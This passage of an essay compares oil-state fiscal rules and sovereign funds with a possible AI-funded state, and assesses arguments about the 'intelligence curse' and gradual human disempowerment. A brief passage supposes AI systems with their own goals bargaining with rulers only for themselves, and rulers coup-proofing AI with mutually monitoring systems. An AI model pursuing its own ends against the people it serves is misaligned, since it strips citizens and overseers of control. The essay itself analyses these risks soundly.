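The rule is a guideline from a government white paper, which most of parliament supported. No court enforces it, and it explicitly allows governments to spend more in bad times. Official Norwegian Reports' *Fiscal policy in an oil economy* (2015), a review by a government-appointed commission, reports that spending rose well above the 4 percent path after the stock market slump of 2002 and again after the financial crisis of 2008–09. Both times, governments planned to hold spending roughly constant after inflation until the fund had grown enough to bring spending back to the path.

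In May 2020, during the pandemic, Norway's government forecast a withdrawal of 419.6 billion kroner, or 4.2 percent of the fund, according to Daily Sabah's *Norway to exceed SWF spending cap first time in over a decade* (2020). The final figure was 364.9 billion, which would be about 3.7 percent. IPE, a pensions magazine, reports that spending rose to 397.2 billion in 2021 and that the government planned to cut it to 322.4 billion in 2022 as emergency programs ended.

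Norway's governments have therefore broken the 3 or 4 percent figure several times and returned to it each time. This is good evidence that they take it seriously, but the commission points out that they were also lucky, because each slump was short. A long one would force them to choose between cutting services and abandoning the rule.

Norway's Ministry of Finance expects politicians to overspend. It notes in its *National Budget 2024* that crises raise spending more than booms reduce it, and that some emergency measures survive because ending them is politically difficult. The ministry has estimated that spending 2.7 percent of the fund's value in normal years would bring the long-run average to about 3 percent.

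The rule has been less successful at separating the budget from the oil price. Research summarized by the Economic Research Forum (2018) compared Norwegian budgets before and after the rule began in 2001 and found that government spending still tended to rise with the oil price afterward. The Forum explains that high prices made the fund grow quickly, so a fixed percentage of it gave governments more to spend during a boom. Vargas (2025) notes in the IMF paper *Norway Selected Issues* that some studies found budgets followed commodity prices even more closely after the rule than before.

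Stock markets now also affect how much the government can spend under the guideline. The fund was worth more than 20 trillion kroner in February 2025 and just under 18 trillion in April. Three percent of the difference is about 60 billion kroner, which is why the guideline calls for spreading adjustments over several years.

A larger concern for rentier state theory is that the rule limits the percentage of the fund a government withdraws, but not the amount. The fund's value more than doubled between the start of 2020 and the start of 2026. Fund money rose from 21.5 percent of budget spending in 2024 to a planned 26.8 percent in 2026, without any government having to break the rule. If the fund reached about 70 trillion kroner, roughly three times its present size, 3 percent of it would cover today's withdrawals and replace all taxes on the mainland economy. The rule would not prevent this,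 although Norway is a long way from it.

Vargas recommends adding a limit on the growth of spending itself, and expects resistance from people who want the fund to pay for welfare or climate programs now. Governments can also get around spending rules. The commission worried most that Norway might pay for programs from the state's oil income before it reached the fund, because the rule would not count that spending, but it found relatively little of this in 2015. The deposit rule applies only to money the state collects, so it did not cover the half of the oil rent that Mork estimates went to private firms and their workers.

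### Alaska's dividend

In 1976, Alaska's voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state can invest the principal but can't spend it. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings by a simple majority vote.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid part of its oil fund's earnings to nearly every resident as an annual dividend. Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the fund, hoped that people who received a yearly check would object if politicians raided it. For a long time they seemed to. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent of voters opposed using some of the earnings for government.

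The legal formula set total dividend payments at about a tenth of the fund's earnings over five years. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, which paid $1,022 instead of a little over $2,000. The state supreme court upheld the veto the next year, ruling that the dividend needs an annual appropriation like other spending.

In 2018 the legislature capped yearly withdrawals at about 5 percent of the fund's average value but did not repeal the old dividend formula. The capped withdrawals can't cover both the full dividend and the state's services, so the two have competed for money in every budget since. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor that year after promising full dividends, but the legislature mostly paid less. Residents received $3,284 in 2022, when oil was expensive, and $1,000 in 2025, when the old formula would have paid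 more than $3,500.

Dividends created a constituency that defends the payments more than the fund. Supporters of a large dividend have repeatedly proposed withdrawing more than the 5 percent limit to pay for it, which would leave less for future Alaskans. The amendment protects the principal and the dividend's supporters protect the earnings from other uses, but neither stops the state from paying out too much of the earnings.

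Alberta, a rough comparison, also set up an oil fund in 1976, but without a regular dividend or constitutional protection, and in 1987 it stopped depositing a share of its resource income. By early 2024 its fund held about C$23 billion, while Alaska, with less than a fifth of Alberta's population, had around US$80 billion in its fund. Dividends may have contributed to the difference, but Alaska's guaranteed deposits and protected principal would probably have produced most of it without them.

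Alaska also shows that a government can have a well-protected fund without depending on taxpayers. The state abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no general sales tax. Unlike politicians in Norway, who argue about taxes when money is short, Alaska's politicians argue about the size of the dividend.

### Funds that governments emptied or rewrote

Chad offers the closest thing to a test of whether outsiders can impose a fiscal rule. In the late 1990s, oil companies wanted the World Bank to support a pipeline from landlocked Chad through Cameroon to the coast, and the Bank wanted assurances about how Chad would spend the revenue. Chad's parliament passed a law that sent 10 percent of royalties and dividends to a fund for future generations. Of the rest, 80 percent was for priorities such as health, education and roads, 5 percent for the oil region and 15 percent for the general budget. The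 money passed through an account in London, and a committee that included civil society groups had to approve spending.

Chad's oil began to flow in 2003. In December 2005, while President Idriss Déby faced rebels in the east, parliament abolished the future generations fund, doubled the general budget's share to 30 percent and made security a priority. The World Bank suspended its loans and had the London account frozen. Déby threatened to stop the oil, and within months the Bank accepted a weaker agreement. In 2008 Chad repaid its pipeline loans early and the Bank withdrew.

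The World Bank had real power over Chad only until the pipeline was built. Once the wells were producing, Chad needed the Bank's money much less than the Bank had assumed in their agreement. Foreign oil companies lose bargaining power in the same way, a pattern known as the obsolescing bargain.

Nigeria's Excess Crude Account failed for a different reason. No law required governments to leave money in it, and a president who saved was partly saving for rivals to spend. From 2004 the federal government put oil income above a budgeted price into the account, but the constitution requires the federal, state and local governments to share such income, and the governors wanted their part. The account held about $20 billion at the end of 2008, under $4 billion two years later, and less than half a million dollars by 2022. Low oil prices in 2009 justified some of the withdrawals, but governments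 kept draining the account when oil cost over $100 a barrel.

Russia's National Wealth Fund worked well as savings but did nothing to restrain the ruler. The part the government could readily spend fell from roughly $110 billion when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 to under $40 billion by the start of 2025, after the government used it to cover wartime deficits. The government also suspended its fiscal rule in 2022 and later adopted a looser one. The savings let it put off taxing Russians to pay for the war, but it later raised taxes, including an increase in the value-added tax from 20 to 22 percent in 2026.

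Timor-Leste has done better, at least on openness. Its 2005 law puts all petroleum income into a fund, and citizens can follow the fund in published accounts. The law sets a sustainable annual withdrawal of 3 percent of the country's petroleum wealth, which includes the oil and gas still underground. But the law has not kept spending low, because the government may withdraw more if it justifies this to parliament, and it has done so in most years since the late 2000s. The fund pays for most of the budget, the country's main gas field has stopped producing, and official projections have shown the fund running out in the 2030s.

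Guyana's government easily changed the formula for withdrawals from its sovereign wealth fund. A 2021 law let it withdraw all of the first $500 million that the fund had received the year before, and smaller shares of each further $500 million. The fund received about $1.62 billion in 2023, so the formula would have allowed a withdrawal of $1.15 billion in 2024. Early in 2024, parliament raised the limits to all of the first $1 billion and 95 percent of the second. The government could then legally withdraw $1.59 billion, or 98 percent of the fund's income from the previous year.

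### Funds under the ruler's control

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. It gets money from Aramco dividends, transfers of state assets, borrowing and its own investments, and it spends heavily inside the kingdom on projects such as the new city of Neom. The fund is therefore better understood as a way for the crown prince to direct the economy than as a limit on him. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the board, led by the crown prince, had overruled a panel of the fund's advisers that objected to investing $2 billion with Jared Kushner, the son-in-law of former president Donald Trump.

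Kuwait's Future Generations Fund is much closer to a savings fund. From 1976 the state deposited 10 percent of its revenue every year, though since 2020 it has had to do so only in years of surplus. The fund holds mostly foreign investments and kept the exiled government solvent during the Iraqi occupation. Kuwait then spent more than $80 billion of its savings on the war and rebuilding, so the savings helped both the country and its ruling family survive.

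Kuwaiti law makes it a crime to disclose the fund's affairs without permission, but the elected assembly received reports in closed session. After the assembly returned in 1992, it investigated how the state's London investment office had lost billions of dollars in Spain. A London court later held the office's former chairman, a member of the ruling family, liable for part of the money. Since the emir suspended the assembly in 2024, no elected body has been able to oversee the fund, and the emir can change the fund's laws by decree.

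Judging by these funds, a ruler can apparently be prudent without being accountable. An autocrat who expects to rule for decades has good reason to save for the next fall in the oil price, since running out of money is dangerous. Even a well-managed fund can help the ruler govern without anyone's consent.

### The Santiago Principles

The main international standard for sovereign wealth funds is the Santiago Principles, a set of 24 voluntary principles agreed in 2008 by 23 countries with such funds. Under these principles, a fund should have a clear legal basis, a stated purpose, public rules for deposits and withdrawals, managers who operate independently of its owner, and an audited annual report. It should also invest for financial reasons or disclose its other motives.

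The Santiago Principles were mostly a response to Western governments' fear that foreign states would buy companies for political ends, so they protect the countries that receive the investments more than the citizens who own the money. They set no limit on withdrawals and don't require a legislature to approve them. Each fund applies the principles only as far as its own country's laws allow, so Kuwait can keep its fund secretive. Funds assess their own compliance, and nobody can punish one that ignores the principles. Libya under Qaddafi and Equatorial Guinea under Obiang were in the group that wrote them.

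### Whether rules change spending

Countries with funds and fiscal rules tend to have steadier budgets, but this may be because cautious governments are more likely to adopt them. In 2001, IMF economists led by Jeffrey Davis found that spending followed resource income less closely in some countries with funds, but that this had generally been true before the funds existed. They concluded that prudent countries tended to set up funds, rather than becoming prudent because of them. Later IMF work on resource exporters found that fiscal rules had no clear effect on whether spending rose and fell with commodity prices, but that better political institutions made spending steadier.

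Francesca Caselli and Julien Reynaud, also at the IMF, tried to separate cause from selection across a wider set of countries. A government is more likely to adopt a fiscal rule when its neighbors have one, so they used neighbors' rules as an instrument, much as Cassidy used sedimentary basins. Rules went with smaller deficits in ordinary comparisons, but the average effect disappeared with the instrument. Well-designed rules still seemed to help. (Neighbors also share recessions and ideas about budgets, so the instrument isn't perfect.)

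The clearest evidence that a fiscal rule can limit deficits comes from Italian towns. Italy limited municipal deficits in 1999, then exempted towns with fewer than 5,000 people in 2001. Veronica Grembi, Tommaso Nannicini and Ugo Troiano compared towns just above and just below the threshold, before and after the change. The exempted towns ran larger deficits and lowered their taxes.

That is close to what Norway's rule is supposed to prevent. But the Italian state had authority over the mayors and could penalize them, and nobody has the same authority over a national ruler. The statistics best fit the view that fiscal rules matter when someone else can enforce them, whether a higher government, a court or voters who will remove a government for breaking them.

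### Why rulers might not bind themselves

Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, argues that oil-rich rulers who face no limits have little reason to create any. Adopting the usual remedies, such as audits and transparency laws, is up to the same rulers who benefit from not having them.

In the model, a ruler controls a benefit worth 1 and can keep it, spend it on favors for an elite, or spend it on public goods for citizens. The ruler spends it on a group only if that group's loyalty is worth more than 1 to the ruler, in taxes, votes or military support, and the group has a credible *exit option*, such as moving its money abroad, backing a rival or revolting. If both groups qualify, the ruler serves the one whose loyalty is worth more.

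Suppose citizens and army officers can both exit. Citizens' loyalty is worth 3 to the ruler because they pay taxes, and officers' loyalty is worth 1.5. The ruler serves the citizens. Since they may not trust a promise, the ruler may also have to accept a parliament or public accounts to make it believable. If oil then replaces the taxes, the value of citizens' loyalty falls to 0.5. The ruler serves the officers instead and has no reason to offer citizens any control. If foreign guards then reduce the value of the officers' loyalty to 0.8, the ruler keeps everything.

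The model would also explain why Wiens and colleagues found that oil kept autocracies in place but did not undermine democracies. Where elections already limit the ruler, citizens' loyalty stays valuable even after oil replaces their taxes, because the ruler still needs their votes.

Wiens offers no systematic test. Venezuela looks like a counterexample, since it became democratic in 1958 after decades of oil production. Wiens argues that Venezuela's presidents still controlled oil spending through state agencies whose budgets congress did not oversee, so elections came without real limits on the executive. That is a fair description of Venezuela's budget, but the theory becomes hard to refute if every oil state that democratizes is found to have lacked real limits.

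As a remedy, Wiens suggests making rulers rely more on income taxes, but the paper's own argument implies that a ruler who has no reason to publish accounts also has no reason to become dependent on taxpayers.

But rulers are not always secure. A ruler who needs a loan, an ally or popular support may accept limits, as Déby did before the pipeline was built and Kuwait's emir did when Iraq claimed the country. This fits the model, in which a threat can make citizens' loyalty valuable again, but it makes reform less hopeless than the model first suggests. Much depends on timing and on whether the new rule gives anyone the power to defend it after the emergency. Kuwait's assembly had that power for decades. Chad's oversight committee could refuse to approve payments, but it could not stop parliament from changing the law.

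Politicians who expect to lose office have another reason to accept a fiscal rule, because it will also bind their opponents. Jens Stoltenberg's government introduced Norway's rule in March 2001 and lost power after an election that September. The next government kept the rule, and in October 2026 Stoltenberg, by then finance minister, presented a budget that stayed within it. A ruler who never expects a rival to control the money doesn't have this reason to accept limits on spending it.

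## The argument from oil states to AI-funded states

Since 2025, several writers have argued that AI could free most governments from depending on their people, much as oil freed Kuwait's. They mean *labor-replacing AI*, AI that does most paid work more cheaply than people can. A government could then fund itself by taxing AI companies, and its budget would hardly depend on its citizens' wages. No government funds itself this way yet, so these writers rely heavily on oil states to show what would follow.

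### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), gives the fullest version of the argument. They argue that "powerful actors" (states, companies and large bureaucracies) care about ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening revolt. A government that taxes wages wants those wages to rise, so it builds schools and roads, runs reliable courts and lets people start businesses.

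Labor-replacing AI would remove a government's financial reason to invest in its people. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the employee costs. In their scenario, companies stop hiring beginners, then replace more senior staff as the systems improve. Revenue from wage taxes shrinks, and governments turn to taxing the companies that make and use AI. A government that expects no tax from children later has no financial reason to pay their teachers, even if parents still want human teachers. A government that used its AI taxes to give everyone an income might also fall behind rivals that spent the money on more AI.

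Better security would weaken the other reason. Drago and Laine expect AI to let states spot nearly every major threat to their power, while cheap armed drones could make an uprising hopeless. Watching a whole population used to take large numbers of informers, police officers and analysts. *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* similarly argues that a government that needs fewer of them has fewer people who can stop it by refusing to cooperate.

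The earlier example of a selfish ruler shows why the argument depends on both changes. That ruler paid for welfare only when the threat of overthrow was serious, so better surveillance could end the payments. But a ruler who earned the money back in taxes would keep paying no matter how small the threat was.

Drago and Laine accept that neither change takes away anyone's vote. They expect autocracies with labor-replacing AI to succumb to the curse, and think democracy is probably necessary to escape it. A gloomy conclusion about democracies also requires showing that elections would stop working once voters had little economic importance.

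### Two ways out, and why Oman is not a third

Drago and Laine see two ways for a country to break the resource curse completely. It can build institutions that share the money, as they think Norway did, or it can diversify, which they define as moving toward industries that employ many people. They doubt that many countries could copy Norway, and quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who pointed out that the country already had a stable democracy, a capable bureaucracy and little corruption when it found oil.

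Governments would find it hard to diversify away from AI, because labor-replacing AI would most change the industries that employ many people. Drago and Laine also expect governments to have less reason to try, since AI does not run out as oil does. They therefore recommend developing AI that helps people work rather than replaces them, spreading control of it widely, and strengthening democratic institutions before the change comes.

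Their example of diversification, Saudi Arabia, is less encouraging than they suggest. They connect its economic reforms to its better treatment of women, and many more Saudi women do now work. But the country is still an absolute monarchy, so the state's greater need for workers has not yet given them a say in government.

In Oman, Sultan Qaboos built schools and clinics in response to a revolt. Drago and Laine give three reasons why this would not help people in an autocracy funded by AI:

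- *The ruler's incentives stay the same.* A frightened ruler still earns nothing from the people, so Drago and Laine do not count this as breaking the curse. This seems inconsistent, because voters do not change what a government earns from its people either, yet Norway counts.
- *The ruler can return to repression.* That is possible, but Oman has kept its public services for decades since its left-wing movements disappeared.
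- *AI would make revolt much less dangerous to the ruler.* This reason is the most convincing, because Eibl and Hertog's evidence suggests that oil-rich rulers share when they are afraid. It is also a forecast about technology, which the history of oil states cannot confirm.

### Taxes, soldiers and laws

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps, without a coup or a sudden AI takeover. People influence a state by voting, but also because it cannot function without them. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states to illustrate what happens when a state needs its people less, then examine three ties between the state and its people that AI could weaken.

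One tie between states and their citizens is taxation. They argue that states living mainly on taxes from AI profits "will have little incentive to ensure citizens' representation". Another is the security apparatus, since police and soldiers can refuse an order and machines might not. The last is the legal system. Politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, let it write them and rely on it to explain existing law. People would remain formally sovereign, but AI would do most of the work of making and applying the law.

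Oil states provide good evidence about taxes and partial evidence about security, since Bahrain's ruler has replaced local police with outsiders. They provide little evidence about the legal tie because, although some Gulf states employ foreign judges, those judges apply laws that the rulers can read and change.

The comparison also fits only part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. They think even the people at the top could lose control, whereas oil seems to have made rulers more secure. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of their paper, accepts that states would have less reason to serve citizens, but expects power to concentrate among officials, executives and owners of capital. It argues that if AI reliably did what its owners wanted, a few dozen leaders could ask it whether they were about to lose power, and cooperate to prevent that. It estimates that, in a world with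 such reliable AI, all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by unreliable AI.

One of the paper's authors replied that rulers can keep formal power without having real control. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, although he has very little say over the money. Another participant in the discussion objected that English kings did not lose their power gradually, since Parliament's side beheaded one and overthrew another. Oil states look much more like the critique's forecast, in which a small group at the top keeps its power and the rest of the population has little.

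Another part of the critique is that people could live on investment income instead of wages. The reply is that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, while someone who lives on investments or benefits depends on the state to protect them. That dependence can be serious. When Kuwait withdrew people's citizenship, some reportedly lost access to their bank accounts and pensions.

### Errors in the use of oil evidence

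Drago and Laine list Norway with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that get most of their earnings from resources rather than from their citizens' work. Later in the same essay, they say oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's state revenue. That figure is about right, so Norway does not belong on the list.

The mistake affects their argument, because they attribute Norway's escape to "excellent governance alone". Norway also had a diversified economy and kept taxing its people, so it used both of the ways out they describe. Its example therefore cannot show that good institutions would hold up in a state that no longer needed taxpayers. They also suggest that the intelligence curse will be taking hold when a government's revenue looks more like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo than that of the average rich country. A government could meet that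 test while still getting more than two thirds of its revenue from sources other than AI.

Congo is a weak example for a different reason. Drago and Laine contrast its poverty with $24 trillion of minerals in the ground, but untapped minerals give a government no income. Total state revenue is only about $100 per person a year by a rough calculation, and mining supplies about a third of it. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had more than $8,000 of resource rent per person. Congo's government could not have funded public services like Oman's with its mining money. The World Bank passage they quote also blames conflict, political upheaval and authoritarian rule, rather than a government too rich to need its people. Equatorial Guinea, which they mention only in a quotation, would have supported their argument much better.

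*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper that proposes "token taxes" on the use of AI models, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and says that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty". This is wrong for Oman, which has generous public services, and for Saudi Arabia, where citizens have free public health care and schooling and many have government jobs. Both countries have many badly paid residents, but most are foreigners. Poverty did become extreme in Venezuela, but only after oil income collapsed, so it is not a good example of a government that neglects its people because it is rich.

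The three countries are Drago and Laine's list without Norway. Both works cite research from the 2000s by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors as evidence of the resource curse, but the papers that Drago and Laine link to are about how institutions, especially colonial ones, made countries rich or poor, and do not test what resource income does. Drago and Laine have better sources, including Eibl and Hertog, and their wording became more careful over time. Drago wrote in *The Intelligence Curse*, an earlier essay that the series replaced, that rentier states end in abject poverty "in most cases", which the series changed to "in many cases".

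Token taxes could also help create the problem that Irwin and colleagues want them to solve. They worry that states will neglect citizens once revenue comes from AI, and token taxes would provide such revenue. Their design reduces this danger somewhat by taxing only final consumers, because the state would then need people who can afford AI services.

*AI Risk and the Resource Curse* raises the concern that human rights could suffer if most people contribute little economic value. It repeats a World Bank warning that developing countries "highly dependent on primary commodities" face more conflict and worse government. That warning is subject to the measurement problem Ross described, since poverty itself can make a country look dependent on commodities.

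Most of these mistakes concern living standards, where the evidence for a resource curse is weak. The evidence that oil helps autocracies last is stronger. An argument based on it would imply less poverty than Drago and Laine predict, but would give about as much reason to worry about who holds power.

### Objections and replies

A reader of the series objected that the standard account of the resource curse is doubtful, and that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that institutions explain their different outcomes. The reply cited Terry Lynn Karl's argument that the source of a state's revenue shapes its institutions, and noted that other scholars had cited it nearly 5,000 times. It also quoted the sociologist Miguel Centeno on nineteenth-century Latin America. Peru's income from guano, bird droppings sold as fertilizer, let its government abolish a regressive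 tax in 1855 and put off building a modern tax system.

The reply shows that the theory is influential and that easy money can keep a state from learning to tax, but it does not answer the point about Norway and Congo. Karl also argued that oil helped to stabilize Venezuela's democracy for decades, which fits poorly with the idea of a simple oil curse.

Another reader thought that people were much more likely to lose control through an AI-assisted coup, propaganda or lobbying than through having too little economic power, which takes effect slowly. The reply was that coups and lobbying become easier once people have no economic role, and that economic pressure may act quickly if AI speeds everything up, though the series admittedly says little about propaganda. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also ranks coups as the greater danger, partly because society could see a gradual loss of influence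 happening and respond later.

Kuwait gives some support to both sides. Decades of oil income did not remove its elected assembly. The emir suspended it in a day, but by then Kuwaitis paid few taxes and held few essential jobs, so they had little they could withhold to resist him. This also makes it risky to delay a response, because the people who most want to respond may no longer be able to.

AI might also make people so cheap to support that even a mostly selfish elite would do it. Suppose the cost of welfare fell from 10 to 1 for the selfish ruler in the example, who has an income of 100. If the ruler faced a 5 percent chance of overthrow without welfare, paying for it would be worth 96, compared with 95 for doing nothing. Even a much more secure ruler could therefore have reason to pay for cheap welfare, unless it did nothing to reduce the risk of overthrow. People in such a state could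 live comfortably but have no say in how it is run, like many Gulf citizens.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) is more optimistic. It predicts that AI will enlarge the tax base, allowing governments to provide more public goods without raising tax rates. But governments don't always provide the public goods they can afford, as with clinics in Equatorial Guinea.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that democratic governments would want to spend the money on their people because voters do not want to starve. If AI took most people's jobs, nearly everyone would demand redistribution, rather than just a poor minority. They also use *selectorate theory*, which explains policy by the number of supporters a leader needs. A ruler with 100 to spend can give 20 each to five essential supporters but only about 2 each to 51 voters, so a leader who needs 51 votes can probably win more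 cheaply by providing good schools and hospitals. The same reasoning applies whether the 100 comes from wages, oil or AI.

It depends on elections continuing to decide who governs. Goldstein and Salib draw on a theory in which elites accept democracy because it makes their promises to share wealth believable to people who might otherwise revolt. If AI made revolt impossible, elites would lose that reason. Goldstein and Salib answer that new technology may also give ordinary people powerful weapons, and that AI systems with goals of their own might bargain with rulers. Neither possibility is very reassuring, since the weapons would endanger everyone and the AI systems might bargain only for themselves.

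Goldstein and Salib also point out that Marx expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis, and that democracies produced the welfare state instead. But industrial workers could stop the mines and railways, and labor-replacing AI would take that power away. The economist Carvalho also worries that AI could concentrate the economy and undermine democracy, and recommends competition policy and changes to political institutions. No large, established democracy has replaced nearly all its taxes with oil money, so we can't use oil states to test directly whether elections alone would be enough.

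## Where income from AI would resemble oil income and where it would differ

### AI income in late 2026

So far, some of the largest profits from AI have gone to the companies that make chips for it. Nvidia, the American company whose processors run most large AI systems, earned $65.3 billion after tax in the three months to October 25, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centers accounted for 93 percent of its revenue. Four quarters of the same profit would total about $261 billion, nearly three times what Aramco earned after tax in 2025.

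Aramco paid most of its income to the Saudi government. Nvidia's profits belong to private shareholders, and the American government gets its share mainly through tax. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter. Even at the full federal rate of 21 percent, it would pay about $70 billion a year in tax, a little over 1 percent of federal revenue.

AI already adds noticeably to South Korea's tax revenue. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, which make memory chips for data centers, earned operating profits of 244.9 trillion won (about $180 billion) in the first half of 2026. Jun (2026), in *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion*, reports that the government was on track to collect over 50 trillion won more tax than the 415.4 trillion won it had forecast in April, an excess of about an eighth.

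Most rich states still depend on taxes on work and spending. According to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025), personal income tax and social security contributions supplied an average of 49 percent of tax revenue in its member countries in 2023. Taxes on consumption supplied 31 percent and taxes on company profits only 12 percent. To replace income tax and contributions, taxes on company profits would have to bring in about five times as much.

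There is also little sign yet that governments depend less on workers. Between 2011 and 2023, income tax on wages grew relative to GDP in 18 of the 29 countries with data. But according to the OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026), aging populations are putting pressure on labor income, which pays for most pensions and health care, and technology that replaces workers may add to that pressure.

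### How AI income compares with oil income

| Feature | Oil states | AI in late 2026 | Better or worse for citizens than oil? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects the income | The state | Private companies, which states tax | Better, while states need other taxes |
| Customers | Mostly foreign | Foreign and domestic | Better where the home market is large |
| Mobility | Wells can't move | Profits can move, data centers can't | Mixed |
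| Depletion and prices | Oil runs down and prices swing | AI doesn't run down, but competition could erase the profit | Worse if the profits last |
| Workers | Few, but able to stop exports | Few, with a slower effect if they strike | Somewhat worse |
| Earlier institutions | Usually autocratic | Mostly democratic | Better, except in places such as China and the Gulf |

Private ownership of AI helps citizens for now, because a government that takes a fifth of AI profits must still get most of its money from its people. Oil-producing governments also once took only a share of the profits of the Seven Sisters, the Western companies that dominated the oil industry, but they later took nearly all of the profit. The American government could do the same more easily than Iran could when it nationalized its oil in 1951, because the main AI companies are on American territory. While these companies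 remain private, the greater danger may be that they use their wealth to buy political influence.

Oil states sell mostly to foreigners, so their own people can be poor without hurting sales. AI companies in the United States sell a lot to households and businesses at home. If Americans lost their wages, many of these customers would have less to spend, so both the companies and the government have a reason to keep people solvent. That reason would weaken if AI companies sold mainly to one another, to the armed forces or abroad. South Korea's chip makers already export most of what they make.

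Governments of countries that buy AI from abroad would lose wage taxes and have no AI rent to replace them, because the profits would go elsewhere. This would leave them poor rather than independent of taxpayers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country like Britain that relies on foreign AI companies. In the simulation, about 13 percent of the country's output goes abroad as license fees, and foreign owners use the money to buy about 69 percent of its capital. These figures depend on an assumed price markup and on a rule that foreigners can spend the fees only on local assets, so they illustrate the danger without predicting its size.

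A government can tax an oil well heavily because nobody can move it. An AI company can't easily move a data center either, but it can assign its models and patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and record the profit there. In Wossnig's simulation, moving servers abroad did not reduce the revenue from a well-designed tax, but tax revenue fell from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output when the company became better at shifting profits.

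Wiens and colleagues argue that mobile wealth restrains governments. Mobile AI profits might do the same, but the government would be bargaining with the owners of AI companies. People who own no shares would benefit only if the results of that bargaining, such as reliable courts, also protected them.

Oil eventually runs down, and countries have tended to become more democratic after their production peaked. Citizens of an AI-funded state could not count on a similar decline. But competition could make the income disappear. Suppose an AI service costs $2 to run and replaces work worth $30. A company without rivals charges $20 and makes $18 of rent, and a government that takes half of that gets $9. If rivals release similar models that anyone can download and the price falls to $3, the government gets 50 cents and customers save $27 instead of $10.

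In Wossnig's simulation, competition left almost no rent to tax, which would stop the government from becoming a rentier state. But it barely changed workers' share of income, so it would not bring back people's wages. AI income will probably swing as oil income does, at least for South Korea, because the memory chip market has long had booms and slumps.

AI companies need even fewer workers than oil companies for each dollar they earn. Nvidia had about 36,000 employees in early 2025. Even if it now has 50,000, it earns about $5 million a year after tax for each of them, twice what Aramco earns per employee before income tax. Some workers in the industry can still stop production. Samsung avoided a major strike in May 2026 by agreeing on bonuses with its workers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea's AI tax windfall a 'golden window' for investment*. Samsung's workers were bargaining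 over their own pay, as Kuwait's oil workers were in 2016.

A strike at an oil terminal stops the income almost at once, whereas a strike at a chip factory delays new data centers but leaves the chips already installed running. Chip workers therefore put less immediate pressure on a government funded by AI services than oil workers put on the Shah, and AI that ran the factories would reduce their power further.

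The difference that most favors citizens is that AI's largest profits arise in countries such as the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, which had competitive elections and broad taxes before the money arrived. In South Korea, the windfall quickly became a public issue. *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?* (Jung, 2026) describes a dispute in which the government wanted to share chip makers' unexpected gains more widely, while business and labor clashed over how far the government should reach into company earnings. Angolans, by contrast, learned about much of Sonangol's unbudgeted spending only after the IMF had found the gap in the accounts.

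Norway's success gives reason for optimism about the next few years, when income from AI will add to ordinary taxes, but it is much less informative about a democracy where AI income has replaced those taxes.

### Repression without soldiers

Oil money pays for soldiers and police, but they can desert, demand more pay or refuse to shoot. Even foreigners hired into Bahrain's security forces have protested over wages. AI surveillance and armed drones could replace some soldiers and police.

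In the earlier example, a selfish ruler with an income of 100 faced a 15 percent chance of overthrow. Suppose automated repression costs 1 instead of 4 and lowers that chance to 1 percent.

| Ruler's choice | Money left | Chance of survival | Expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for welfare | 90 | 97% | 87.3 |
| Repress, and soldiers obey | 96 | 97% | 93.1 |
| Repress, but many soldiers defect | 96 | 88% | 84.5 |
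| Automate repression | 99 | 99% | 98.0 |

A ruler who relies on human soldiers prefers welfare only if the chance that they will obey is below about one third. Automation removes the doubt about obedience. It is also worth buying when the threat is slight, since a ruler with a 5 percent chance of being overthrown has an expected payoff of 95 from doing nothing and 98 from automating.

Cheap repression also makes it less likely that a selfish elite would support people, even if AI made doing so cheap. In the earlier example, welfare that cost 1 was worth buying when the risk of overthrow was 5 percent. Once machines have lowered that risk to 1 percent, welfare can remove at most 1 percent. If it halved the remaining risk, the ruler would pay for it only if it cost less than about 0.5. A ruler who recovered the cost of schools through taxes would still build them, but would have less reason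 to give people a vote.

The weakest assumption is that the machines will obey the ruler. The people who maintain them might turn them against the ruler, as army officers have often done with their troops. If this danger added 5 percentage points to the risk of overthrow, automated repression would be worth 93.1, no more than obedient soldiers. Hackers or a foreign supplier might also disable the system, and its developers could train it to refuse some orders. Rulers might respond by coup-proofing their AI, for example with rival systems that monitor each other.

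The Shah and Qaddafi had plenty of money for weapons, but both fell after many of their soldiers stopped fighting for them. This suggests that the reliability of a government's forces matters a great deal. The history of oil states can't show how reliable an automated force would be, because every force that oil money has bought included people.

### If every large economy changed at once

Oil states have never had to supply everything they need themselves. They hire engineers and nurses from abroad, buy aircraft from countries with large industrial workforces, and rely on foreign armies. Kuwait regained its independence in 1991 because a US-led coalition drove out Iraqi forces. Most of that coalition's members depended on their own people for taxes and soldiers.

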